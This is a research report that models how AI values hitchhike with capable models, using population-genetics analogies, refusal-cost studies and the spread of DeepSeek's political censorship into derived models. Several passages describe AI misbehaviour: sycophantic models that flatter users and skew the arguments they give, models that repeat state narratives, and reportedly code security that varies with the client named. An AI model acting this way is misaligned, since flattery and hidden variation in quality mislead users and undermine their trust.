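This is 0.47 with one retrained version, 0.82 with ten, and 0.86 with an unlimited number. Gilestro derives a similar rule for models trained on other models' output. One sample of real data per generation keeps two-thirds of the original data's diversity, and ten keep 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. In both cases the number of independent sources matters, but going beyond about ten adds little.

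### Which uncertainty matters most

The ranges of s, v and the starting share are all wide, but they don't affect the results equally. The table starts from the political stance with s = 0.18, v = 0.03 and a starting share of 5%, which gave an h of 0.63 and an F of 0.37. It then varies one quantity at a time. F again refers to a 95% market share with proportional growth.

| Quantity varied | Range | h | F |
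|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share, p0 | 1% to 31% | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Selection coefficient, s | 0.10 to 0.42 a month | 0.46 to 0.81 | 0.17 to 0.66 |
| Retraining rate, v | 0.2 to 0.003 a month | 0.14 to 0.95 | 0.001 to 0.91 |

The upper starting share is Anthropic's share of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2025. The lowest value of s is a low estimate based on revenue, and the highest is based on the growth of the most successful models on OpenRouter. The high value of v is the rate that Grok's single change would imply, and the low value is the rate assumed for readiness to defer.

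The retraining rate is by far the largest source of uncertainty, partly because its range is about 70-fold, against roughly fourfold for s. Doubling v has the same effect on h as halving s, since only their ratio enters the formula. The starting share matters less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds only nine months to the sweep.

Errors in v also affect F disproportionately, because v is in the exponent. A tenfold increase in v raises F to the tenth power, so an F of 0.91 becomes 0.37. Better revenue data would narrow the estimate of s, but repeated measurements of models' answers to the same questions would improve the prediction far more.

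The ranking of the three traits is more secure than the figure for political stances. Readiness to defer has an F of 0.80 even with the slowest growth and smallest starting share in the table, if its assumed rate is right, while tone has an F of only 0.17 even with the fastest growth and largest starting share. Their order would reverse only if v for readiness to defer were many times higher than assumed.

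The figures in the table apply only if the model wins. Growth at 0.18 a month for 33 months would be exceptional, and Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI in revenue had already fallen to about zero within a year. Charlesworth mentions a genetic equivalent of a model that stalls, the partial sweep, in which a favoured mutation spreads through only part of the population. If the model stalls at half the market after 16 months, 61% of its use, or 31% of the market, still has the original political stance. The market has lost less than a tenth of its diversity in political stance.

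Rivals can also limit the spread of the leader's values by matching its capability independently. For a value that nobody ever changes, with s = 0.18 and a starting share of 5%, Stephan's equation gives an h of 0.50 if 1% of rivals' use gains the capability each month, and about 0.9 if 0.1% does. How fast rivals catch up therefore matters more than the retraining rate for a trait as stable as readiness to defer is assumed to be.

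## What changes if buyers care about the value itself?

All the predictions so far are for neutral values, but some values affect which model buyers choose. A model that refuses many requests may lose customers to one that refuses fewer. Other values will always appeal to a minority of customers, whichever model is ahead.

### A value that costs customers

Let k be the monthly growth that a model loses because of one of its values. If the model is more capable than its rivals, it grows at s − k relative to them, so it still spreads if k is smaller than s. With s = 0.18 and k = 0.05, the model and its value take 23 months to go from 5% to half the market, instead of 16 months with k = 0.

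Harmful alleles can spread for the same reason. Hartfield and Otto (2011), in *Recombination and hitchhiking of deleterious alleles*, calculated the probability that a harmful allele takes over a population alongside a favoured one. This probability rises with the advantage of the favoured allele and falls as the harmful allele does more harm.

The cost matters more once there are versions of the winning model without the value. A retrained version with the same capability grows at the full rate s, so it outgrows the original at rate k, however large s is. Let F again be the share of the winning model's use that has the original value, and suppose that versions attract new users in proportion to their current use, apart from the cost. Then

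dF/dt = −vF − kF(1 − F).

The first term is retraining. The second is competition between the versions, which is strongest when each has half of the use. The solution is

F = (v + k)/(k + v × exp((v + k)t)),

which reduces to the earlier exp(−vt) when k is zero.

The table shows how much of the whole market has the costly value for s = 0.18, a starting share of 5% and v = 0.003, the rate assumed earlier for readiness to defer. Neither the equation for F nor these figures come from a published source.

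| Cost, k, per month | Highest share of the market with the value | Month of the peak | Share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 39 | 70% |
| 0.02 | 81% | 38 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 37 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 34 | 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0 | close to 0 |

A disadvantage of 0.02 hardly lowers the value's peak share of the market, but it halves the share that remains after ten years. At 0.05, two-thirds of the market has the value after three years, and almost none does after ten. Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated cultures, where a slightly inferior variant could hitchhike to a majority but lost that majority sooner than a neutral one.

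Competition between versions can't begin until someone makes a version without the value. If v is zero and no rival matches the capability, a value that buyers dislike spreads to the whole market and stays there. In practice v probably rises with k, because people have a reason to remove a value that drives customers away, as other companies did with the political restrictions in DeepSeek's models. The model's developer has the same reason to remove it, and may be the only one who can if the weights are closed.

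### Copper tolerance and dying hybrids

In the wildflower *Mimulus guttatus*, a harmful gene spread with a useful one. The plant grows on the waste of a copper mine at Copperopolis, California, where mining began in the 1860s. Of 2,796 mine plants tested, 99.8% tolerated copper, compared with 8.7% of plants from 15 populations within 40 km. But when botanists crossed mine plants with plants from a village in Wales, many of the seedlings turned yellow and died.

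Earlier researchers had never managed to separate the two traits, so a single gene might have caused both, which would make the deaths a side effect of copper tolerance rather than a hitchhiking trait. Wright, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus*, tested this with descendants of a mine plant. For seven generations, breeders had crossed the tolerant offspring with compatible plants from elsewhere in California, which replaced most of the mine plant's genome except the region around the tolerance gene.

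The team tested 4,340 of these plants for copper tolerance and for a genetic marker 0.83 map units from the tolerance gene. They confirmed that recombination had separated the marker from tolerance in 36 plants. They crossed 18 of the 36 with a Welsh plant and counted the dying seedlings in blocks of 60. Most tolerant plants produced 45–62% dying seedlings, and most non-tolerant plants 5–15%. The two exceptions were a non-tolerant plant with unusually many dying offspring and a tolerant plant with unusually few. Tolerance and seedling death must therefore come from two separate genes, which the team's genetic map puts less than half a map unit apart.

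Wright and colleagues then looked for the loss of variation that a sweep causes near the selected gene. They compared 108 plants from the mine with 72 from two populations 2 km and 9 km away. At 11 markers unrelated to the tolerance gene, average heterozygosity was 0.77 in the mine and 0.82 outside it. At eight markers close to the gene, it was 0.45 in the mine and 0.73 outside. If the mine population had just descended from a few founders, it would have lost variation throughout the genome.

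However, variation was lowest beside the lethal gene, whereas a simple sweep would reduce it most beside the tolerance gene. The team suggests several explanations, including errors in the map and a sweep that began from several tolerant plants, and can't rule out that selection favoured the lethal gene directly. They also ran Maynard Smith and Haigh's two-locus model for up to 150 generations of strong selection. A neutral allele within half a map unit of the tolerance gene could rise from 5% to a high frequency, even if 5–10% of plants had the tolerance gene at the start, as long as nearly all of those plants also had the neutral allele.

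The lethal gene has no known effect except in hybrids, and the two neighbouring populations lack the Welsh genes that trigger it. Its selective disadvantage, k, was therefore probably close to zero in the mine while it spread. The case shows that a harmful trait can hitchhike while its harm is hidden, but not that it can do so while selection acts against it.

A convention in an AI model can also have a drawback that buyers don't see. In Gilestro's merging experiments, models trained to sort lists in opposite directions worked much better separately than after merging. A buyer who tested either model alone would have had no reason to avoid its convention.

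### What refusals cost

Among value traits, refusing requests has the best evidence on how much it puts users off. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation as a natural experiment, measuring whether users sent another message after the model's first answer in public conversation logs for 15 models.

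The effect could be measured precisely in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would have exaggerated the effect. For the model Koala-13b, the raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment, because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whether or not the model refuses.

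The effect of refusals also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced further messages by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. Among users of GPT-3.5 in the risky sample, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

Kireyev measured only whether a conversation continued, but someone who gives up on one question may return the next day. If 10% of a model's users met a refusal each month and 5% of those left for good, k would be 0.005. Even if half of all users met a refusal each month and 10% of those left for good, k would be only 0.05. These percentages are hypothetical, but they suggest that k is small compared with an s of 0.18.

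People dislike refusals much more in direct comparisons. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other answers. But unlike a customer who leaves a model, a Chatbot Arena voter doesn't give up the model's capability by rejecting its answer.

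The way a model refuses also matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still below satisfaction with the made-up answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. A developer can therefore reduce k and keep the value by having the model explain its refusals.

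Buyers who want fewer refusals already have alternatives. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scores models on 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse. Higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals, although refusing earns points in three categories, including suicide and self-harm. The open-weight model Hermes 4 scored 57 in its reasoning mode, GPT-4o 18 and GPT-5 11. ChatGPT still passed one billion monthly app users in 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If refusals greatly reduced demand for a model, OpenAI should have lost many users to less restrictive models.

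### Flattery, privacy and a boycott

Some values attract customers, which makes k negative. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant. 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

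Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a limit to this demand. They had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and a more flattering version was 59 points more likely. People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again when their choice could affect which chatbot they got later, though this result was only weakly significant.

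The experiments are compatible because they used different comparisons. People may prefer some flattery to none but not want more than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their standard chatbot with 54 other models and found it about as flattering as the average. At that level, k is probably slightly positive for a little more flattery and may also be positive for much less. A value like this can spread without hitchhiking, because buyers' preferences pull every model towards the same level.

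What people say they want is a poor guide to k. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and had them choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training data. Yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. A model's leanings on political or moral questions are harder to discover than a company's privacy policies, so buyers are probably even less likely to act on them.

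Trust did not reliably lead to use either. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. But 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT.

The largest test of buyers' principles so far concerned a company's conduct rather than a trait of its model. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon without guarantees against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed a deal within hours. The next day, ChatGPT app uninstalls rose by 295%, compared with a usual daily change of 9%, according to The News' *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026). Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, according to Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI*. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* notes that the United States and Israel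 attacked Iran that same Saturday, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the contract.

The boycott's organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters, or about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the count includes people who had only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott. Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May. A fall from 50% to 46.4% in five months corresponds to a growth disadvantage of about 0.03 a month. Competition surely caused some of the fall, so the boycott's lasting effect was probably smaller than that.

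The Pentagon behaved very differently from these consumers. It would not accept Anthropic's limits and bought from a competitor. A market can contain millions of buyers for whom k is almost zero and a few large ones for whom it decides the purchase.

### A value that some people always want

Maynard Smith and Haigh also considered a locus where selection maintains both alleles, A and a, but much more weakly than it favours B. Such alleles recover after a sweep, so the retained share, h, describes only a temporary state. The lasting outcome depends on whether any copy of A survives.

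A market works the same way if some customers always want the rival value. Suppose a tenth of customers want a model that will criticise a certain government, and every leading model declines. A developer that offers an equally capable model without this restriction can win those customers, so one surviving version is enough for the rival value to recover.

For a diploid population of N organisms, the 1974 paper gives the probability that A disappears as

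P ≈ exp(−θNrR).

R is A's frequency before the sweep. The factor θ, usually between 1 and 2, converts a new variant's advantage into its chance of surviving its first few generations. The formula does not include the selection coefficient, s.

In the haploid case, A can survive only if recombination puts it on a chromosome with B and that chromosome's descendants then avoid dying out by chance. When B has frequency p, about NrRp(1 − p) such chromosomes arise per generation. Because a fraction p of the population already has B, each of these chromosomes has an advantage of about s(1 − p) over the average organism, and therefore a θs(1 − p) chance of becoming established.

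Adding up these chances over the whole sweep removes s. B rises at a rate of sp(1 − p), so the time it spends at each frequency is proportional to 1/s, which cancels the s in the chance of establishment. In other words, stronger selection leaves less time for the right recombinant to arise but gives it a better chance of success if it does. The expected number of established recombinants is θNrR multiplied by the average of (1 − p) as p goes from 0 to 1, which is a half. The probability that there are none is

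P ≈ exp(−θNrR/2).

The exponent is half as large as for diploids because N haploid organisms have half as many chromosomes.

Maynard Smith and Haigh used simulations to test the formula because it relied on so many approximations. Each run started with 200 haploid organisms. One had B and a, and 100 of the other 199 had A. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.01, B died out in 70 runs and took over in 17. A disappeared in seven of those 17, compared with a predicted 7.45. Across all 15 combinations of s and r, B took over in 380 runs and A disappeared in 75 of them, compared with a predicted total of about 78.

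Selection still has a small effect through θ, which fell from 1.65 at s = 0.1 to 1.18 at s = 0.3 in these simulations. With r = 0.01, tripling s raised the predicted chance of losing A only from 0.44 to 0.55.

### Ten deciders or a thousand

In a market, N is the number of people and organisations that independently decide which values their models have. Each unit of use involves one value at a time, so the haploid formula applies. But retraining doesn't need a partner with the rival value. This removes one factor of (1 − p) from the derivation and restores the full exponent, θNvR, where R is the chance that a change brings in the rival value.

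The next table gives the probability that the rival value disappears during the sweep when R is a half and θ is 1.44, which corresponds to s = 0.18. It uses the two monthly rates assumed earlier for readiness to defer and political stances. The adaptation to retraining and the figures are original to this report.

| Monthly rate, r or v | Independent deciders, N | Chance of loss, recombination | Chance of loss, retraining |
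|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.00002 | less than 0.000001 |

With ten organisations making the decisions, the rival value probably disappears at either rate. If each has a 0.003 probability of changing a value in a given month, together they make about one change in 33 months, even if all of them use the winning model throughout. A thousand organisations make about a hundred changes in the same period, and only one of the resulting versions has to succeed for the rival value to survive.

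Market concentration therefore matters more here than the ratio r/s. At a rate of 0.003 with 1,000 deciders, raising s from 0.10 to 0.42 increases the chance of loss under recombination only from 0.29 to 0.48. Raising the number of deciders, N, from 100 to 10,000 reduces the chance of loss from 0.90 to 0.00002. The retraining rate matters as much as N because the two enter the formula only as a product, so 1,000 deciders protect a value no better than 100 who change it ten times as often.

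The right N depends on who can change the value. If thousands of companies can fine-tune an open-weight model, N may be in the thousands. If only the developers of closed models can change it, N is close to the number of developers, with large ones counting for more. The market shares in Zou's survey give an effective number of only 2.4 for American consumers, because more than four-fifths of them use ChatGPT or Gemini as their main assistant.

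With so few deciders, the formula is only a rough guide. Maynard Smith and Haigh derived it for populations in which one organism is a tiny fraction of the total, and they tested it only at N = 200. With ten equal deciders, a model has 10% of the market as soon as one adopts it, so it can't start at 5%. Luck also has about as much influence as selection. In ten haploid organisms, drift alone removes half the heterozygosity in about seven generations, well before a sweep with s = 0.18 could finish. A rival value could therefore disappear without a sweep, unless demand for it is strong enough to prevent this.

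The length of a generation also affects the chance of loss, although it doesn't affect v/s. The table assumes that every decider reconsiders its choice each month. If they reconsider once a quarter, both s and v are three times as large per round of decisions. For 1,000 deciders at the lower rate, the chance of loss under recombination then falls from 0.34 to about 0.15, because luck has less effect when choices are less frequent.

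Complete loss is also easier to reverse in a market. A lost gene returns only through a new mutation or from another population, but a developer can train a missing value into a model again, or bring back an old model whose weights someone has kept. The loss lasts until someone able to do this thinks the remaining customers are worth serving.

Finally, the formula assumes that demand for the rival value is weak compared with s. Maynard Smith and Haigh note that if the forces maintaining A are stronger than s, B can't take over until recombination has put it on a chromosome with A, so A can't disappear. A buyer that insists on a value as firmly as the Pentagon did has the same effect on its part of the market, because it won't adopt the most capable model until someone offers a version it accepts.

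## Did DeepSeek's political answers travel with its models?

Researchers have measured few value traits in both an original model and its derivatives. One of the few is how models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, answer questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and it spread because it was cheap to use and good at mathematics and programming. On many questions about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, R1 repeats official Chinese positions or declines to answer.

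If the hitchhiking model applies, anyone who copies R1's weights should also get its political answers, until someone changes them. A developer who acquires R1's abilities without copying its weights should get the political answers only if the training data includes them.

### Measurements of the original models

DeepSeek's political answers probably stem from Chinese law. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security review, according to Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*.

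The main government test comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the political part had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

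The DeepSeek models' answers contained four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models' answers, though the absolute numbers were fairly low. Such narratives appeared in 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

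CAISI had a stake in the results. It was carrying out a presidential plan to evaluate Chinese AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented its findings as proof of American dominance. But academic studies have found similar results. A study in PNAS Nexus tested Chinese and foreign models on more than 100 political questions. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, while no model from outside China exceeded 10%, according to Investor.bg's Bulgarian-language article *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were inaccurate only 8% of the time.

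Some published rates are far higher. Free Press Journal cites an estimate that R1 refused or deflected about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. The rates differ partly because CAISI looked for particular talking points, while the higher figure includes any answer that avoids the question, and the choice of questions also affects the result.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed academic test of R1's censorship. They collected questions about China from Reddit and Twitter and generated more with GPT-4o. They removed any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored, so R1 censors 100% of this set by construction. To measure how often R1 censors in general, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% on 86. Its lowest rate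 was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

About 97% of the censored answers in the main set were stock statements favourable to China, and the rest were refusals. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles. The trait seems to appear mainly when someone asks directly about a sensitive topic, which many commercial uses never involve.

The trait also varies by language. After translation, R1 censored 99.6% of the 10,030 questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found a larger contrast in a model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. The model endorsed about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A derivative that loses the trait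 in English may still have it in Chinese.

Some censorship comes from DeepSeek's service rather than the model's weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit of DeepSeek's own API on 646 sensitive topics and 20 neutral ones, in which the API sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. Naseh and colleagues likewise found that official chat websites censored questions that the same models answered when run privately. A company that downloads the weights avoids these filters but still gets whatever behavior the model learned in training.

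### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer political questions and published the result as R1 1776. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. Naseh and colleagues report that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges, and checked that the model's mathematics and reasoning had not suffered.

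Independent tests support the main claim. R1 1776 censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions. But it may have become less accurate. On a sample of 600 questions, two OpenAI models compared its answers with those R1 gave when the researchers bypassed its restrictions. One judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described a dissident as a student leader at Tiananmen. This result needs confirmation because the judges were AI models and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with a method of their own.

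Another test found that compressing a model could bring back its old refusals. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. They applied it to a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, the model refused none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese government, but a quantized, or compressed, copy refused ten groups of them. Perplexity had been serving the quantized version to customers, and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

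The retraining calculation assumed that a replaced value never returns. If compression or other changes restore it in some copies, its share of use doesn't fall to zero but settles at the restoration rate divided by the sum of the restoration and replacement rates. For example, if people remove the value from 4% of use a month and accidents restore it in 1% of the changed use, it eventually occupies a fifth of use. Quantized copies are common, so a developer who tests only the full-precision version can miss the version that most people use.

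### Distillation onto another base model

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples from R1, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. These distilled models gained much of R1's ability in mathematics and programming. The table shows how they and other models responded to the questions that R1 censors.

| Model | Relation to R1 | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
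|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's general model, which contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Qwen and Llama models that learned from R1's output | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity's retrained version of R1 | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba's own reasoning model | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |

Naseh and colleagues chose the questions because R1 censors them, so any other model would probably score lower. Even so, the distilled models' rates are close to zero. Most of their few refusals were about Tiananmen, so the researchers suspected that a few censored answers got into the training data.

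Rager and colleagues reached a different result for the largest distilled model. Using a program that searches for refusals, they found that the model refused topics including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, whereas the Llama model they used for comparison refused none of them. Such a search will find more refusals than a fixed set of questions does. But they counted a term as refused only if the model declined at least half of the requests about it, so rare refusals can't fully explain the disagreement. Differences in how the two teams ran the model may have contributed. The safest conclusion is that distillation greatly weakened the trait on ordinary questions in English but may not have removed it.

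How much of R1's censorship passes to a distilled model depends heavily on the training examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan after training on ten such answers, and 95.5% after training on 30, which made up about 3% of the training data. Some censorship also spread to other Chinese topics, while the model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed.

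An American AI company, CTGT, tested the opposite case, in which the training data never mentions China. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by its founder under the name cgorlla, describes how the company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for finance. The company asked DeepSeek V4 Flash and the newly trained models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, to separate censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings.

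On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's model had a 45-point gap between Chinese and other subjects. Every student was within one point of the gpt-oss model it started from. Several readers objected that this was obvious, because finance examples contain nothing about Tiananmen. The founder replied that the purpose was to learn whether the trait could pass through unrelated data.

Under some conditions, a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that doesn't mention them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it in students that share their teacher's base parameters, even after researchers have filtered all traces of the trait from the data. The effect does not occur when teacher and student come from different base models, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). CTGT's students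 had an American base and a Chinese teacher, so theory predicted that the trait would not transfer. The company plans to repeat the test with a Chinese base model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the study covers just one pairing and doesn't establish why the trait didn't transfer.

Distillation onto another company's base resembles recombination more than retraining. The Llama base already has its own political answers, just as a chromosome carrying the b allele has its own neutral allele, and distillation adds DeepSeek's capability alongside those answers. If the training data contains no political examples, the capability transfers without DeepSeek's political answers.

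### Fine-tuned versions and Western products

Many companies fine-tune a Chinese model directly and so keep its base. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that the output of some still followed Chinese political orthodoxy. This finding comes closest to the hitchhiking prediction, because retraining changed the models for a new market but did not reliably replace their political answers. The study covers Chinese models in general, including Qwen, and not only DeepSeek.

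Western products also use Chinese models. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Uber Eats built its search and delivery functions on Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service chatbot relied heavily on Qwen. Semafor reports that the programming company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

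Neither outlet reports a test of these products' political answers. CBS News asked Qwen itself whether China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs, and Qwen denied it. That answer is weak evidence of what Uber's or Airbnb's customers would see, because customers seldom ask these products about Xinjiang and the companies may have restricted them to questions about their own business.

Versions of Qwen that give different political answers have begun to appear. On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI published one based on Qwen3.8-27B, after measuring how often the original censors political questions in Chinese. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that nobody had independently replicated the measurements by 1 November. Hirundo, an Israeli company, has also announced a "Westernized" Qwen. Both companies benefit commercially if buyers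 think the original needs correcting.

Hirundo also reported that the security of code from Qwen3-Coder changes with the client named in the system prompt. A political refusal is obvious to whoever receives it, but a company would notice a difference in code security only by running careful comparisons. If independent tests confirm the finding, this trait could spread unnoticed more easily than the political answers.

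### How much of the use has changed?

CBS News reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to more than 45% by June 2026. Over about 18 months, that is an s of roughly 0.2 a month for the group, similar to Anthropic's estimated growth against OpenAI in early 2026. The group includes models from several developers, and price explains part of its growth.

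Tests have found the political trait in DeepSeek's V3, R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Flash, though at different strengths and with different questions. If each of the four successors had only an even chance of keeping the trait, all four would keep it one time in 16. The actual chance for each is probably much higher than even, since Chinese law requires politically acceptable answers from public services. Any rapid loss would have to come from changes other people make to the models.

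For the trait to disappear from half of the group's use in those 18 months, people would have had to replace it in about 4% of the remaining use each month. No published figures show whether they did. R1 1776 and the modified Qwen models show that companies sometimes remove the trait, but nobody reports these models' share of use. Other developers publish copies that refuse almost nothing, but CTGT's founder says most users and businesses don't choose these by default.

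Five of the 18 direct derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 were fine-tunes. If R1's family had the same mix and every fine-tune replaced the political answers, 28% of R1's direct derivatives would answer political questions differently from the original. This is a rough upper limit by number of models, which may not match their share of use. R1's actual mix may be different, and Ito and Takaguchi's finding suggests that some fine-tunes keep the answers. The estimate also leaves out distilled models, which don't have R1's weights.

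CAISI's scores allow an estimate of the effect on the whole market. Suppose Chinese models handle 45% of questions like CAISI's and behave like V3.1, while American models handle the rest and endorse party talking points 2.5% of the time. The average rate of endorsement would then be 3.6% in English and 6.8% in Chinese. Even if every user switched to V3.1, the English rate would reach only 5%. A trait can therefore travel with a model almost intact and still change few of the answers people receive. The effect would be larger with R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it has tested.

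People may have changed DeepSeek's political answers mainly where buyers noticed them. Perplexity's case fits this idea, because its customers ask about history and politics and censored answers would damage its main product. Semafor reports that financial firms hesitate to use models with a Chinese base, partly because inherited censorship might distort assessments of subjects such as China's property sector. Uber, Airbnb and Cursor sell services where political questions rarely come up, and no outlet reports that they retrained the political answers.

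The six distilled models don't fit as well. DeepSeek was transferring reasoning ability, and there is no sign that it wanted to remove political restrictions for foreign buyers. The restrictions weakened because the new base models lacked them and the training data seldom included them. How DeepSeek transferred the capability mattered more than anyone's attention to the values.

### What the case cannot settle

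Use of DeepSeek's models is poorly measured. Downloads from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST, but a single download may serve a million customers or never be run. OpenRouter records actual use, mostly by software developers. Downloads of DeepSeek's consumer app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, according to Free Press Journal.

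DeepSeek's political answers also aren't a neutral trait. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, and distrust of Chinese censorship may have contributed to the app's decline. Selection against the trait would slow the spread of unmodified versions. DeepSeek also hasn't won on capability alone. According to NIST, CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 found that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones.

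Similar answers don't prove common descent. Chinese developers follow the same law, so their models can acquire the trait separately. Training data can also produce it in models developed outside China. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A rise in such answers across the market could come from state media in the training data, even if nobody used DeepSeek. To show that a derivative inherited the trait, researchers need to compare the derivative with its own base model, as CTGT did.

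Naseh and colleagues found that the trait persists in private copies of R1. If those copies had answered like American models, the result could have counted against the prediction, because the trait would have belonged to DeepSeek's service and could not have travelled with the weights. A 45-point gap in CTGT's students, matching their teacher's, could also have counted against it. Values would then have spread through finance examples alone, and separating them from capability would be much harder than the hitchhiking model assumes.

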